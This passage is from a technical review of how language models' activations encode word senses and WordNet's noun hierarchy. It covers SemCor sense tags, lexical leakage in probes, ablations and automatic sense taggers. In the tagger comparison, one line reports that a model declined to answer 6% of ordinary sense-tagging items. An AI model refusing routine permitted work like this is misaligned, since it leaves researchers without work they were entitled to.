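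This limit affects the distances in Llama. Scott and colleagues' sentences include the one about the muddy bank, as well as "The crane waded through the shallow water" and "The crane lifted the steel beam". The two crane sentences are identical up to "crane", so a left-to-right model must give the word the same activation in both, and the distance is zero. In other pairs, the sentences begin differently but the clue still comes after the ambiguous word. The activations differ, but the model cannot have used the clue to separate them. The medians therefore mix pairs in which the model could identify the sense with pairs in which it couldn't.

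Qorib, Moon and Ng (2024), in *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models*, found that left-to-right models did worse on tests of word meaning than a much smaller encoder. One possible reason is that a left-to-right model's activation for a word can't reflect the words after it. The model can still interpret the sentence correctly, since activations at later tokens can combine "bank" with "river". In Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?*, models explained the meaning of words in context with up to 98% accuracy. A model writes its explanation after processing the whole sentence, so it can do this even if the activation for the word itself is ambiguous.

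A researcher who needs the word's own activation can include the preceding sentences in the model's input, since SemCor consists of continuous texts and earlier sentences often reveal the sense. The researcher could also keep only occurrences with a clear clue before the word, or give the model the sentence twice and use the activation from the second copy. There, the activation at "bank" can reflect "river" from the first copy, but it can also reflect the first "bank", which might strengthen the influence of the word form.

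The activation at the end of the sentence is computed from all the context, but it represents the rest of the sentence as well as the ambiguous word. Two sentences about rivers might have similar final activations even if one contains "bank" and the other "boat".

### Invented words with known meanings

Tagged text depends on WordNet's list of senses and on the people who applied it. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) avoided both dependencies in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* by inventing ambiguous words. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories in which an invented word replaced two real ones, such as "structalade" for both "structure" and "marmalade". They called such words pseudo-homonyms because the two meanings are unrelated.

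They also made pseudo-hypernyms from pairs of similar words. "Papango" replaced "mango" and "papaya", so it acted as a more general word for both. Each corpus had 50 invented words of one kind. For the models in this test, they replaced only half of the occurrences of the original words, so the models learned those words too.

The test compared three sentences:

- **Neutral:** "This is another structalade, like the other one."
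- **With a clue:** the same sentence, with "marmalade" in place of "one".
- **Reference:** the neutral sentence, with "marmalade" in place of "structalade".

If x₀, x₁ and y are the activations at the end of these sentences, the effect of the clue is:

shift = cos(x₁, y) − cos(x₀, y)

A positive shift means the clue brought the sentence with "structalade" closer to the one about marmalade. Regneri and colleagues averaged the shift over both original words and five sentence patterns. Pseudo-homonyms shifted towards the right meaning in the middle layers, but pseudo-hypernyms hardly shifted.

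They suggest two explanations for the difference. The model may keep the general meaning of "papango" when a more specific one isn't needed. Alternatively, "mango" and "papaya" may be so similar to "papango" that any shift would be small.

The clue came after the invented word, so these left-to-right models could not have used it in that word's activation. Regneri and colleagues therefore measured activations at the end of the sentence. Their result supports the importance of the middle layers but does not show that the activation for "structalade" itself separates the two meanings. The clue sentence also contains "marmalade", which could make its activation resemble the reference even if the model had not disambiguated the word. Adding "marmalade" to a similar sentence about an unrelated, unambiguous word would show how large that effect is.

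In neutral sentences, pseudo-homonyms leaned towards the more frequent of their two meanings, similar to the frequency-weighted blends found in static word vectors. This suggests that when no clue comes before "bank", its activation will often be closer to the more common sense, even if the words after it are about a river.

### How much of the word form remains?

An activation can reflect the right sense and still depend heavily on the word form. For each ambiguous word in their study, Ait Hou and Hwa took SemCor sentences for two senses that were far apart in WordNet, then compared activations in four kinds of sentence pairs:

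| Pair | Same word | Same meaning | Invented similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 0.30 |
| B | Yes | No | 0.22 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.15 |
| D | No | No | 0.07 |

The similarities in the last column are made up to illustrate the calculation. Ait Hou and Hwa define a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (B − C) / (A − D)

In the example, R is (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.30 − 0.07), or about 0.30. R is 1 when similarity comes entirely from the word form, and 0 when form and meaning contribute equally.

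The ratio can be converted into a share. Let F be the similarity that a shared form adds and M the similarity that a shared meaning adds. If the two simply add up, as Ait Hou and Hwa found to be approximately true, then B − C = F − M and A − D = F + M. The share that comes from form is:

F / (F + M) = (1 + R) / 2

In the example, form adds 0.15 and meaning adds 0.08, so form accounts for about 65% of the total. The next table applies the formula to the ratios for five of the models.

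| Model | R, first layer | R, near the middle | R, last layer | Form's share, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 60% |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 77% |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 63% |

Form has less influence in deeper layers, but it has more influence than meaning at every layer of every model. For Llama 2 70B, the ratio averaged 0.45 across layers, which gives form a share of about 73%. The pattern also appeared in recent Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, so the age of SemCor's texts does not explain it.

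These shares may be somewhat too high because WordNet synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing or occur in the same contexts, which lowers the similarity of pairs in group C. Ait Hou and Hwa also measured neurons inside each layer, while most comparisons with WordNet use the layer's output. They found the same order of similarities in the output of the attention heads, but the exact shares could differ in the layer's output.

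Ait Hou and Hwa found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a typical layer responded very differently to a word's two senses. A classifier that used only such neurons in GPT-2 identified the sense with 91% accuracy, compared with 69% for randomly chosen neurons. The 91% may be too high because they used sense labels to select the neurons. Still, a small group of neurons can carry much of the information about sense while contributing little to the similarity between whole activations.

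The influence of form also seems to be concentrated in a few directions. To find them, Ait Hou and Hwa took 62 words, subtracted the average activation of each word's synonym from that of the word itself, and looked for the main patterns in the differences. Removing 20 directions from GPT-2's 3,072-dimensional activations lowered the average ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. In Pythia 1B, it fell from 0.59 to 0.29. Removing 50 made the ratio negative in both models, so synonyms were more similar than different senses of the same word.

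## What do sense-tagged contexts show about taxonomic structure?

If a model's activations for "bank" differ between sentences about rivers and sentences about mortgages, a study can give each sense its own position instead of choosing one sense for the word. The comparison works as follows:

1. Collect occurrences of words that people or a program have tagged with WordNet senses.
2. Run each sentence through the model separately and record the activation for the tagged word at a chosen layer.
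3. Attach each activation to the synset in its tag.
4. Average the activations for each sense, or keep every occurrence as a separate point.
5. Compare the distances between the points with tree distances, or train a probe to predict WordNet relations from the points.

For "bank", SemCor supplies 25 riverside occurrences and 20 financial ones. Averaging each group turns the word into two points. With one point each for "slope" (the landform) and "institution" (the organisation), there are six pairs:

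| Pair | Tree distance |
|---|---|
| Bank (riverside) and slope | 1 |
| Bank (financial) and institution | 2 |
| Slope and institution | 9 |
| Bank (riverside) and institution | 10 |
| Bank (financial) and slope | 11 |
| Bank (riverside) and bank (financial) | 12 |

A single vector for "bank" cannot fit both of the word's positions in WordNet. Giving each sense its own point makes four points, which can match all six pairwise distances. The shared word form makes the two "bank" activations more similar, even though their synsets are the furthest apart, so a study can leave out pairs with the same lemma or report them separately.

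### Averages or single occurrences?

*Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (2020) averages the BERT activations for each sense of a word, then computes the rank correlation between the distances separating these averages and people's judgements of how related the senses are. The same calculation works with tree distances in place of the judgements.

Averaging removes much of the variation between sentences, but it removes less for rare senses. Suppose that each activation is the sense's typical position plus independent variation from the sentence, and that this variation has an average squared length of V. If two senses have n and m occurrences and their typical positions are a squared distance D apart, the expected squared distance between their averages is:

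D + V/n + V/m

With D = 10 and V = 12, senses with 25 and 20 occurrences are about 11.1 units apart. If the first sense has only one occurrence, the distance rises to 22.6. Rare senses therefore look far from everything else. If they also tend to be deep in the hierarchy, the taxonomic correlation rises for a reason unrelated to meaning. Using the same number of occurrences for every sense avoids this.

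Keeping occurrences separate adds 2V to every distance on average, so it does not inflate distances for rare senses more than for common ones. But it makes the distances noisier, and common words dominate because they contribute many more pairs.

### Early results from glosses and example sentences

Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (*Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, 2021) used 230,215 hypernym pairs from the Princeton WordNet Gloss Corpus, which tags words in WordNet's glosses with their senses. To represent a synset, they ran a gloss containing a word tagged with that synset through the model and took the word's activation. They trained a small neural network to predict whether one synset was a direct or indirect hypernym of another. No synset occurred in both the training and test data.

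The network reached an F1 score of 0.82 with BERT's activations and 0.84 with those of RoBERTa, a similar model. With random vectors, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Static vectors, which ignore context, also did well, with F1 scores of 0.77 for word2vec and 0.79 for GloVe. Most of the score therefore did not depend on seeing the word in a sentence.

The best evidence for using tagged contexts is that a word's number of senses made almost no difference to the language models' scores. If the gloss was enough to identify the sense, the model could place an ambiguous word about as well as any other. But contexts did not always help. For names of biological groups, BERT scored 0.48, below word2vec's 0.69. After reading some of the glosses, Aspillaga and colleagues suspected that these had misled the models, because another concept would often have fitted the sentence equally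 well.

They also report that linear probes failed to recover the WordNet hierarchy. This is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.82 that Limisiewicz and Mareček obtained with a linear probe. One difference is that Limisiewicz and Mareček compared words within the same sentence.

In *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, Lin and Ng (2022) used WordNet's example sentences instead of its glosses. They sampled 1,665 chains of three senses in which A is a kind of B and B is a kind of C. Each chain gave three hypernym pairs, and they added an equal number of pairs in which neither sense was a hypernym of the other. To classify a pair, they joined its two BERT activations into one vector and copied the label of the most similar pair in the training data.

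This method was right for 72.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It recognised 66.2% of the A–C pairs, and 82.4% of those where it also recognised both A–B and B–C.

A classifier could get similar results without information about where a concept belongs in the hierarchy. The second sense was more general in every hypernym pair, while either sense could be more general in the other pairs. A classifier that only detected which sense was more general would be right for all the hypernym pairs and about half of the others, or 75% overall. It would also be consistent across a chain, because if B is more general than A and C is more general than B, then C is more general than A. Lin and Ng's classifier did better on unrelated pairs (80%) than on hypernym pairs (65%), so generality cannot fully explain its performance, but it could account for part of both results.

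### A stricter test with SemCor

The most detailed recent study is *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, which Zhihan Cao and colleagues released in July 2026. They took single-word common nouns from SemCor, excluding very short sentences and words at the start of a sentence. The resulting dataset has 68,228 occurrences of 8,159 lemmas, covering 10,409 synsets.

They trained a probe to identify how two nouns are related, choosing among six WordNet relations and "unrelated". For each relation r, the probe computes a score:

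score_r(w, v) = h_wᵀ W_r h_v

Here h_w and h_v are the activations for the two nouns, and W_r is a matrix fitted during training. The matrix turns h_w into a direction, and the score measures how far h_v extends along it. The probe chooses the relation with the highest score. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in each activation. Unlike a distance, the score can change when the nouns swap places, so the probe can distinguish "a robin is a bird" from "a bird is a robin".

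Cao and colleagues took several precautions against inflated scores:

- **Separate lemmas.** They tested the probe only on pairs whose lemmas were both absent from its training data, to prevent lexical leakage.
- **Separate sentences.** They excluded pairs of words that occurred in the same sentence.
- **Direct links only.** The hypernym pairs used for training were one link apart, so the probe never saw an example of a longer path.
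- **Random vectors.** They trained the same probe on random vectors and subtracted its score from the real one.

The random control matters because hypernym pairs made up 28% of the data, so a probe could identify some of them by chance. The raw F1 score for hypernyms was 0.49 with activations from Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.24 with random vectors.

The table shows the scores after this subtraction. ModernBERT is an encoder with 395 million parameters. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. LLaDA and Llama each have 8 billion parameters. The static vectors come from fastText, an older method similar to word2vec. The main results use each language model's final layer.

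| Relation of the second noun to the first | Static | ModernBERT | LLaDA | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More general (hypernym) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| More specific | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Whole | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Part | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

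The probe was much better at recognising that two nouns were unrelated than at identifying any particular relation between them. It also had trouble identifying the direction of a relation. With Llama, it classified only 25% of hypernym pairs correctly in both orders, though this was 18 percentage points more than with random vectors.

These numbers cannot be compared directly with the 0.82 from Limisiewicz and Mareček or the 0.42 from Orhan and colleagues, because they are not correlations. They do show that the hierarchy is much harder to find when a linear method cannot use repeated words or shared sentences. A more flexible probe might find more of the hierarchy, and so might a probe of the middle layers, which often separate senses better than the last layer.

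Synonyms share a synset, so their tree distance is zero, but the probe could barely detect them. Averaging all the activations for a synset may therefore combine points that are far apart in the model's activation space. It is safer to average each lemma's activations separately.

The number of occurrences also overstates the amount of evidence. The 769,979 hypernym pairs come from only 3,571 pairs of synsets, an average of 216 each, and the 95,066 antonym pairs come from 137 pairs of synsets. Statistical uncertainty should therefore depend mainly on the number of different synsets and lemmas.

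### Scores fall with distance

Cao and colleagues next tested the trained probe on 40,085 pairs of noun synsets that were two to nine links apart on a single upward path. Because a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, the probe should also label "animal" a hypernym of "robin".

Every model's scores fell with distance. Llama's score stayed more than 0.10 above the random control at distances of two to six links, but fell below the control at nine. Its average score for hypernyms was 0.15, compared with 0.11 for ModernBERT, −0.02 for LLaDA and −0.06 for static vectors.

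Lin and Ng saw no such decline between one and four links, with accuracy staying between 72% and 74%. Their training data included indirect pairs, so their classifier could learn to recognize distant hypernyms. The probe in the SemCor study learned only from direct links and had to generalize to longer ones. Its failure at nine links shows that distant hypernyms do not follow the same linear pattern as close ones, but the activations may still encode them.

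Most pairs of nouns in a large sample are far apart in the taxonomy, so a model could represent the nearest links fairly well and still have a low taxonomic correlation over all pairs. Reporting the correlation separately for close and distant pairs would show whether this is the case.

### What remains without the word or its context?

To find out whether the information came from the word or its context, Cao and colleagues removed one or the other and trained new probes. For ModernBERT and LLaDA, they masked the word. Llama processes text from left to right, so they used the activation of the token before the word.

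Changes to the model's attention were meant to remove the context. In one version, each token could attend only to itself. In another, each token attended equally to every token available to it, so the model could not pick out the relevant ones.

The table shows the change in hypernym score. The figures for removing the word are averaged over normal and disrupted contexts, and the figures for removing the context are averaged over cases with and without the word.

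| Model | Direct pairs, no word | Direct pairs, no normal context | Indirect pairs, no word | Indirect pairs, no normal context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| LLaDA | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Llama | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.24 | +0.07 |

For direct hypernyms, Llama relied mainly on the word, while the other two models relied somewhat more on context. For indirect hypernyms, Llama did better without normal context. Cao and colleagues suggest this may be because close concepts, unlike distant ones, occur in similar sentences. Sentences about a "gym" and a "building" both contain clues that the word refers to a physical structure, but a sentence about an "object" may contain none.

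The differences between models are less certain than they appear in the table. A bidirectional model can often predict a masked word from the text around it, so masking the word removes less information than it does for Llama. Disrupting attention also puts a model in a state that did not occur in training, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to word meaning.

Much of the hypernym information in Llama's activations comes from the word itself, and even static vectors scored about half as high as Llama on direct pairs. Studies that use bare words can therefore detect part of the hierarchy in a left-to-right model, but they would probably miss more of it in ModernBERT and LLaDA.

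The ablation scores combine words with one sense and words with many, so they do not show how well bare words work when they are ambiguous. Cao and colleagues also did not compare SemCor's tags with a simpler sense rule. To test one, a researcher could keep their activations, replace every tag with WordNet's first sense and retrain the probe. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports that human taggers chose the first sense for 73.7% of the words in SemCor. If errors were random and nouns followed the same pattern, about 54% of pairs would keep the right distance, and a correlation of 0.50 would fall to 0.27.

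Models trained on the sense tags can reach higher correlations. Liétard and Loiseau (2025), in *CALE*, trained models on pairs of SemCor occurrences to place words closer together when they shared a synset. The correlation with WordNet similarity then exceeded 0.50. Before this training, XLM-R, one of the models, was only about 59% accurate at judging whether two uses of the same word had the same sense, where guessing gives 50%. The correlation therefore shows what a model can learn from SemCor, and is not evidence that the original model already organised concepts this way.

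### How contexts can create a correlation

Two activations can be close because their sentences are similar, even if the model has learned nothing about how the words are related. Comparing real activations with random vectors does not detect this, because random vectors contain no information about the sentences.

Glosses often contain the hypernym. WordNet defines one sense of "study" as "a written document describing the findings", and its direct hypernym is the synset for "document" and "written document". If a researcher gives an encoder the text "study: a written document describing the findings", the activation for "study" can reflect the word "document" in the definition. The two words may then look close even if the model had never seen "study" before. A left-to-right model has the same problem if the definition comes before the word.

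Aspillaga and colleagues used glosses as sentences in which other words occur, but this creates a similar risk. The occurrence of "document" could come from the gloss for "study", which would give it a context about findings. The simplest remedy is to use ordinary text. Researchers who need glosses can remove any that mention a lemma from a synset above or below the tagged word. They can also replace "study" with a nonsense word and repeat the comparison. If the nonsense word is just as close to "document", the closeness comes from the gloss.

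**Words in the same branch share topics.** Sentences about robins and sparrows tend to mention nests and trees, and Nava and Wyart found that words occur together less often as their tree distance grows. WordNet's short example sentences are often full of such clues. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019) uses one of them, "he cashed a check at the bank", to identify the financial sense. However, an activation for "bank" that mainly reflected "cashed a check" would also be close to the activations for other financial words.

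SemCor has a related problem. Its text comes from 352 articles, and words from the same article share a topic and a style. Cao and colleagues excluded pairs from the same sentence but describe no such rule for articles. Two related nouns are more likely than two random nouns to come from the same article, so differences in topic and style may have helped the probe recognise unrelated pairs. Taking the two words in each pair from different articles would prevent this.

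A researcher can also estimate how much of a correlation comes from context. Replace every tagged word with the same nonsense word, record the activations again and measure the distances between them. These distances reflect only the sentences. A partial correlation then removes their contribution:

r_partial = (r_mt − r_mc × r_ct) / √((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_ct²))

Suppose the model's original distances have a correlation of 0.40 with tree distances and 0.60 with context distances, and tree and context distances have a correlation of 0.30 with each other. The partial correlation between model and tree distances, controlling for context distances, is then 0.29. This may underestimate what the model has learned, because context also allows the model to identify the right sense.

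**Words in the same sentence can affect each other's activations.** If a sentence contains both "robin" and "bird", the activation for one can include information about the other. Prompts that contain both words of a pair, like those of Diera and Scherp, can therefore show whether a model recognises a relation when it reads the two words together, but not where the model places each concept on its own. In a left-to-right model, the second word's activation can reflect the first but not the reverse, so the order of the words also affects the result.

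The remedy is to run each sentence separately and compare only words from different sentences, as Cao and colleagues did. If a study adds preceding sentences to help a left-to-right model, the longer passages must not overlap either. A method from Coenen and colleagues can measure how much neighbouring text affects a word's activation. They joined pairs of SemCor sentences that used the same word in different senses, then divided the activation's similarity to the average for the right sense by its similarity to the average for the wrong sense. If this ratio falls after joining, the other sentence has moved the activation towards the wrong sense.

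### Where can tagged contexts come from?

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SemCor | Ordinary text with human tags | Small and old, with few examples of most senses |
| WordNet glosses and example sentences | Directly linked to synsets | Hypernyms in glosses, and few examples for general concepts |
| Automatically tagged text | Large and recent | Errors concentrated in some words and senses |
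| Sentences written by a language model | Any number for any synset | Unusually clear and repetitive contexts |

SemCor is one of the largest corpora with manual sense tags, but only about 87,000 of its tags are for nouns, according to *Incorporating Word Sense Disambiguation in Neural Language Models* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2021). The 10,409 synsets in the study by Cao and colleagues are about 13% of WordNet's noun synsets and average fewer than seven occurrences each.

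Example sentences are also unevenly distributed. Lin and Ng found them for 72% of the senses in the lower half of their sampled paths, but only 17% of those in the upper half. A study based on these sentences would provide little evidence about general concepts such as "object", even though links near the top of the taxonomy determine which large branches are related.

Human tags also contain mistakes. Philippov and colleagues asked two language models to tag SemCor again, and each disagreed with about 21% of the original tags. The models chose WordNet's first sense less often than the human taggers did (68.1% of the time for GPT-5.5), which suggests that the humans chose it too readily. Not every disagreement is a human error, but older disambiguation programs became more accurate on separate human-tagged tests after training on the new tags. Philippov and colleagues released both versions,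 so a researcher can compare the taxonomic correlations computed from each. The average depth of the chosen synsets did not change, so the original errors probably did not move words consistently up or down the hierarchy.

A language model can also write new sentences for a sense, such as ten that use "bank" to mean sloping land. The researcher can ask for sentences that hint at the sense before the word appears, which helps when testing left-to-right models. This method can also cover synsets that SemCor lacks. But if the prompt includes the gloss, the sentences may repeat the hypernym. They may also be as unnaturally clear as dictionary examples. Asking for varied topics, banning the lemmas of nearby synsets and having people check a sample would reduce these problems.

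### How accurate are automatic taggers?

Automatic sense tagging has improved quickly. In 2025, Meconi and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 83.2 on a standard set of ambiguous words, about the same as the best specialised program they tested. On a sample of 400 words, GPT-4o scored 82.5 and a human expert scored 91.25.

In 2026, Philippov and colleagues tested newer models on the same standard labels, and the best was right for about 92% of words. The researchers then asked three lexicographers to review labels that GPT-5.5's output had repeatedly contradicted, and corrected the test where at least two agreed. The table shows accuracy on the corrected test of 4,861 words.

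| Tagger | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.4% |
| Glite LENS, a small specialised model | 90.5% |
| WordNet's first sense | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% |

Claude Opus 4.8 tagged the 6% of words that Claude Fable 5 declined to answer. The models chose from a list of WordNet's senses, as they would when tagging a corpus. Since reviewers looked only at labels that GPT-5.5 disputed, the corrected test may slightly favor language models. Even so, the best taggers are now accurate enough for many comparisons, and retagging all of SemCor with Gemma 4 31B cost only $155.

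Accuracy at identifying senses still varies by word. In *WiC is Not WSD* (2026), which uses broader senses than WordNet, the best model accuracy was 97.8% for "bank" but only 76.0% for "club". Researchers doing a taxonomic study should check accuracy on the words they use instead of relying on an overall average.

Tagging errors can badly distort the average activation for a rare sense. Suppose a word occurs 1,900 times in its main sense and 100 times in a rare one, and the tagger is wrong 5% of the time for each. It will correctly assign 95 occurrences to the rare sense, but it will also assign 95 occurrences of the main sense to it. Half the occurrences averaged for the rare sense will then belong to the main sense, even though the tagger is 95% accurate. A tagger that leans towards common senses will make fewer of these errors, but it will also miss more of the rare sense's real occurrences.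 The best check is to have people verify a sample of the occurrences assigned to each sense.

### When the probed model chooses the senses

Tagging introduces a different bias if the researcher tags the words with the same model whose activations are compared with WordNet. Suppose the model misreads "bank" in a sentence about a canoe as a financial institution. The activation for "bank" may then lie close to those for other companies. A human annotator would assign it to the riverside synset, and the poor fit would lower the correlation. The model would assign it to the financial synset, where it fits well, so the mistake would not lower the correlation.

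If the model misreads 20% of words at random and would otherwise have a correlation of 0.50, tags assigned independently of the model would give 0.32, while the model's own tags could still give 0.50. Both figures reflect how the model organises the meanings it infers, but the lower one also reflects how often those meanings are right.

The effect may be smaller in practice, because a model's answer to a tagging question need not match its activation for the word. When asked to choose a sense from a list, Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than always choosing WordNet's first sense, but its activations may contain more information about senses than its answers reflect. Using its tags would also introduce many errors.

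Using a different model to tag the text reduces the bias, though models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes. To address a related problem, Philippov and colleagues tested programs trained on the new SemCor tags against older labels that people had assigned without help from the models. A taxonomic study can similarly compute the correlation on a smaller human-tagged sample as well. If automatic tags for the same sentences give a much higher correlation, shared errors are a likely reason.

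## Can a probe score well by recognising words instead of senses?

A probe can score well on sense-tagged text without using any information about senses. In what is called lexical leakage, the probe learns during training where each word form usually belongs in WordNet, then gives the same answer whenever that form appears in the test.

### How a word form gives away the answer

Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on some of SemCor's 25 riverside and 20 financial occurrences of "bank" and tests it on the rest. Leakage then works as follows:

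1. All the activations for "bank" have something in common, because they come from the same word form.
2. Most of the training examples have the riverside tag, so training adjusts the probe to place activations with this common part among landforms.
3. The test activations have the same common part, so the probe places them among landforms too, whatever their sentences are about.
4. If the test has the same mix of senses, this answer is right 56% of the time.

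If a word has one sense in 90% of its uses, a probe can be right 90% of the time by recognising the word and predicting its most common tag. If the researcher had tagged every word with its first WordNet sense, this probe would always count as right, even when "bank" was tagged as the side of a river in a sentence about mortgages.

How much leaks depends on how the researcher divides the data:

| What training and test data never share | Can "bank" be in both? | What the probe can reuse |
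|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | Yes, in the same sense | The word's exact place in WordNet |
| Synsets | Yes, in different senses | The part of WordNet where the word tends to belong |
| Tokens | No, but "Bank" and "banks" can | Similarities between variants of a word |
| Lemmas | No | Parts of compounds such as "blood bank" |

Keeping the synsets in the training and test data separate does not keep the words separate, because one form can belong to many synsets. For example, the training data might include the riverside sense of "bank" as a kind of geological formation, and the test data the sloping-road sense as a kind of slope. Although no synset occurs in both, a probe that has learned to treat "bank" as a landform is more likely to classify the test sense correctly. If the test data contains the financial sense instead, the same association leads to a wrong answer. Leakage between senses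 can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on how close the senses are in WordNet.

### BERT's results on familiar and new words

*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a probe gains from familiar words. The study used only nouns with a single WordNet sense, from nine categories such as bird, insect, vehicle and tool. It trained a small neural network to judge whether one word was a hypernym of the other, using BERT activations for the two words from separate Wikipedia sentences.

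Half of the pairs were false. To make these difficult, Ravichander and colleagues chose a wrong category from the same broad group as the correct one, so "bumblebee" might be paired with "fish" but not with "tool". The table shows the accuracy in two conditions.

| Input to the classifier | Category word seen in training, noun new | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| Both words, BERT | 92.8% | 58.5% |
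| Both words, best static vectors | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| Category word only, BERT | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

(*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* reverses the first condition in its summary, describing the category word as new and the noun as familiar. It also gives the number of test pairs as 576, which is the number of prompts in a related fill-in-the-blank test. The classifier's three test sets in each condition had between 112 and 232 pairs.)

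Wrong senses can hardly explain the 34-percentage-point drop, because each noun had only one sense. Some category words, such as "tree", are ambiguous, but they appeared in both conditions.

The results for the category word alone show that the classifier needed both words, which rules out the simplest shortcut of learning that "vehicle" is usually a correct answer. The classifier probably learned what activations for vehicle names have in common and used that to recognise new ones. This is evidence that BERT's activations group vehicles together, but it does not show that BERT represents "is a kind of" in the same way for vehicles, birds and tools.

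The 58.5% is weaker evidence that BERT lacks such a general representation. There were only nine categories, so the classifier trained on few category words before being tested on new ones, and it had little chance to learn what all hypernym pairs share. Cao and colleagues' SemCor probe was also tested on new lemmas, but it trained on thousands of synset pairs and clearly beat random vectors.

Results on the fill-in-the-blank test depended on word form in a different way. Ravichander and colleagues gave BERT prompts such as "A robin is a ..." and compared the probabilities it assigned to the nine categories. BERT ranked the right category first for 67.5% of the singular prompts but only 44.1% of the plural ones, and for 36.6% of the nouns it did so in both forms. For "car", BERT favored "vehicle" in the singular and "trees" in the plural. They also allowed any word as an answer, and 12% of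 the 50 answers they examined were fragments of the noun, as in "A penknife is a pen."

These prompts test what BERT predicts, not where a word lies in its activation space. But a researcher can adapt the idea to a probe by changing a word's form while keeping its sense. If a probe trained on "car" fails on "cars", the probe's score depends on more than meaning.

### Capital letters and spaces

Unembedding vectors have no sentence context, but they can still leak information between variants of a word. A model's vocabulary often contains separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "dog" with a space before it. The model's training gives these tokens similar vectors, so a probe trained on one can recognise the others.

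He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, measured this effect in Pythia-160M, a small model whose developers released copies saved throughout its training. They used 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. For each category, they trained a linear classifier on two-thirds of the unembedding vectors and tested whether it could identify the category's tokens in the remaining third. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of the category's tokens it accepted and the share of other tokens it rejected.

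When He and colleagues split the tokens at random, 37% of the category tokens in the test data had a variant in the training data, and the median score in the final model was 0.874. When they kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, the median fell to 0.841. Guessing gives 0.5, so most of the improvement over guessing did not depend on familiar variants.

The classifier's success on nouns for relations depended entirely on the variants, and it never did better than guessing once they were kept together. This category had only 24 tokens, from 14 lemmas. A small average effect can therefore hide a large one in a category with few words.

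The effect also grew during training. At steps 256 and 512, the two splits gave nearly the same results, but in the final model they typically differed by about 0.04. This makes sense because a model starts with random vectors, so the vectors for "dog" and "Dog" are unrelated until training makes them similar. Someone comparing early and late checkpoints could mistake this growing similarity for a better representation of WordNet categories.

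He and colleagues also compared the real categories with random groups of tokens that had similar frequency, length and other properties. All 35 categories beat these groups by step 1000 when the variants were split at random. But the random groups are made of individual tokens, so they rarely include several variants of the same word. They therefore remove both leakage and meaning, and we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributes to the score. A better control would assign random categories to whole words, so that "dog" and "Dog" get the same false label. Any score above 0.5 with the random split would then come from variants.

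To limit ambiguity, He and colleagues assigned a lemma to a category only if at least 60% of its synsets belonged there. This excludes "bank", which has 18 senses. WordNet keeps noun and verb categories separate, so a category can contain at most the word's ten noun senses, or 56% of the total.

The rule appears to count every synset equally, however rarely people use it. A word with three rare senses in one category and one common sense in another would go to the category of the rare ones. The remaining words can have up to 40% of their senses in other categories, and the classifier treats these words as wrong answers for those categories. The rule suits a test of broad categories better than a test of tree distances, because two senses in the same category can be far apart in WordNet.

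### Can right angles reveal wrong senses?

Keeping words separate makes a test harder to pass, but its result must also change when words are matched to the wrong senses. The right angles that Park and colleagues found in the WordNet hierarchy may not meet this requirement, because other researchers found similar angles in categories with no meaning.

In an online critique, these researchers applied Park's method to emotions and to five nonsense categories of about 100 random words each. In both cases, the vector for the overall category was at right angles to differences that involved the smaller categories. The nonsense categories also formed a neat shape with one category at each corner, much like Park's pictures of mammals, birds and fish.

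According to the critique, right angles are common because any two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles. Its second objection was that joy and sadness also seemed to be at right angles, when they should point in opposite directions. One of the paper's authors replied that the plot behind this objection compared sadness with all emotions, and that no vector for joy had been estimated. When that vector was included, the cosine similarity between joy and sadness was 0.22.

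High dimension alone does not explain the angle between a parent and the difference between child and parent. If p and c are the parent and child vectors, have equal length and have a cosine similarity of ρ, then:

cos(p, c − p) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

For unrelated vectors, ρ is about 0 and the formula gives −0.71, whereas a right angle would give 0. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applies Park's method to mathematical concepts, using activations from two language models, and reports nearly the same value, about −0.67 for real parents and −0.70 for random ones. The right angles therefore do not appear for every hierarchy.

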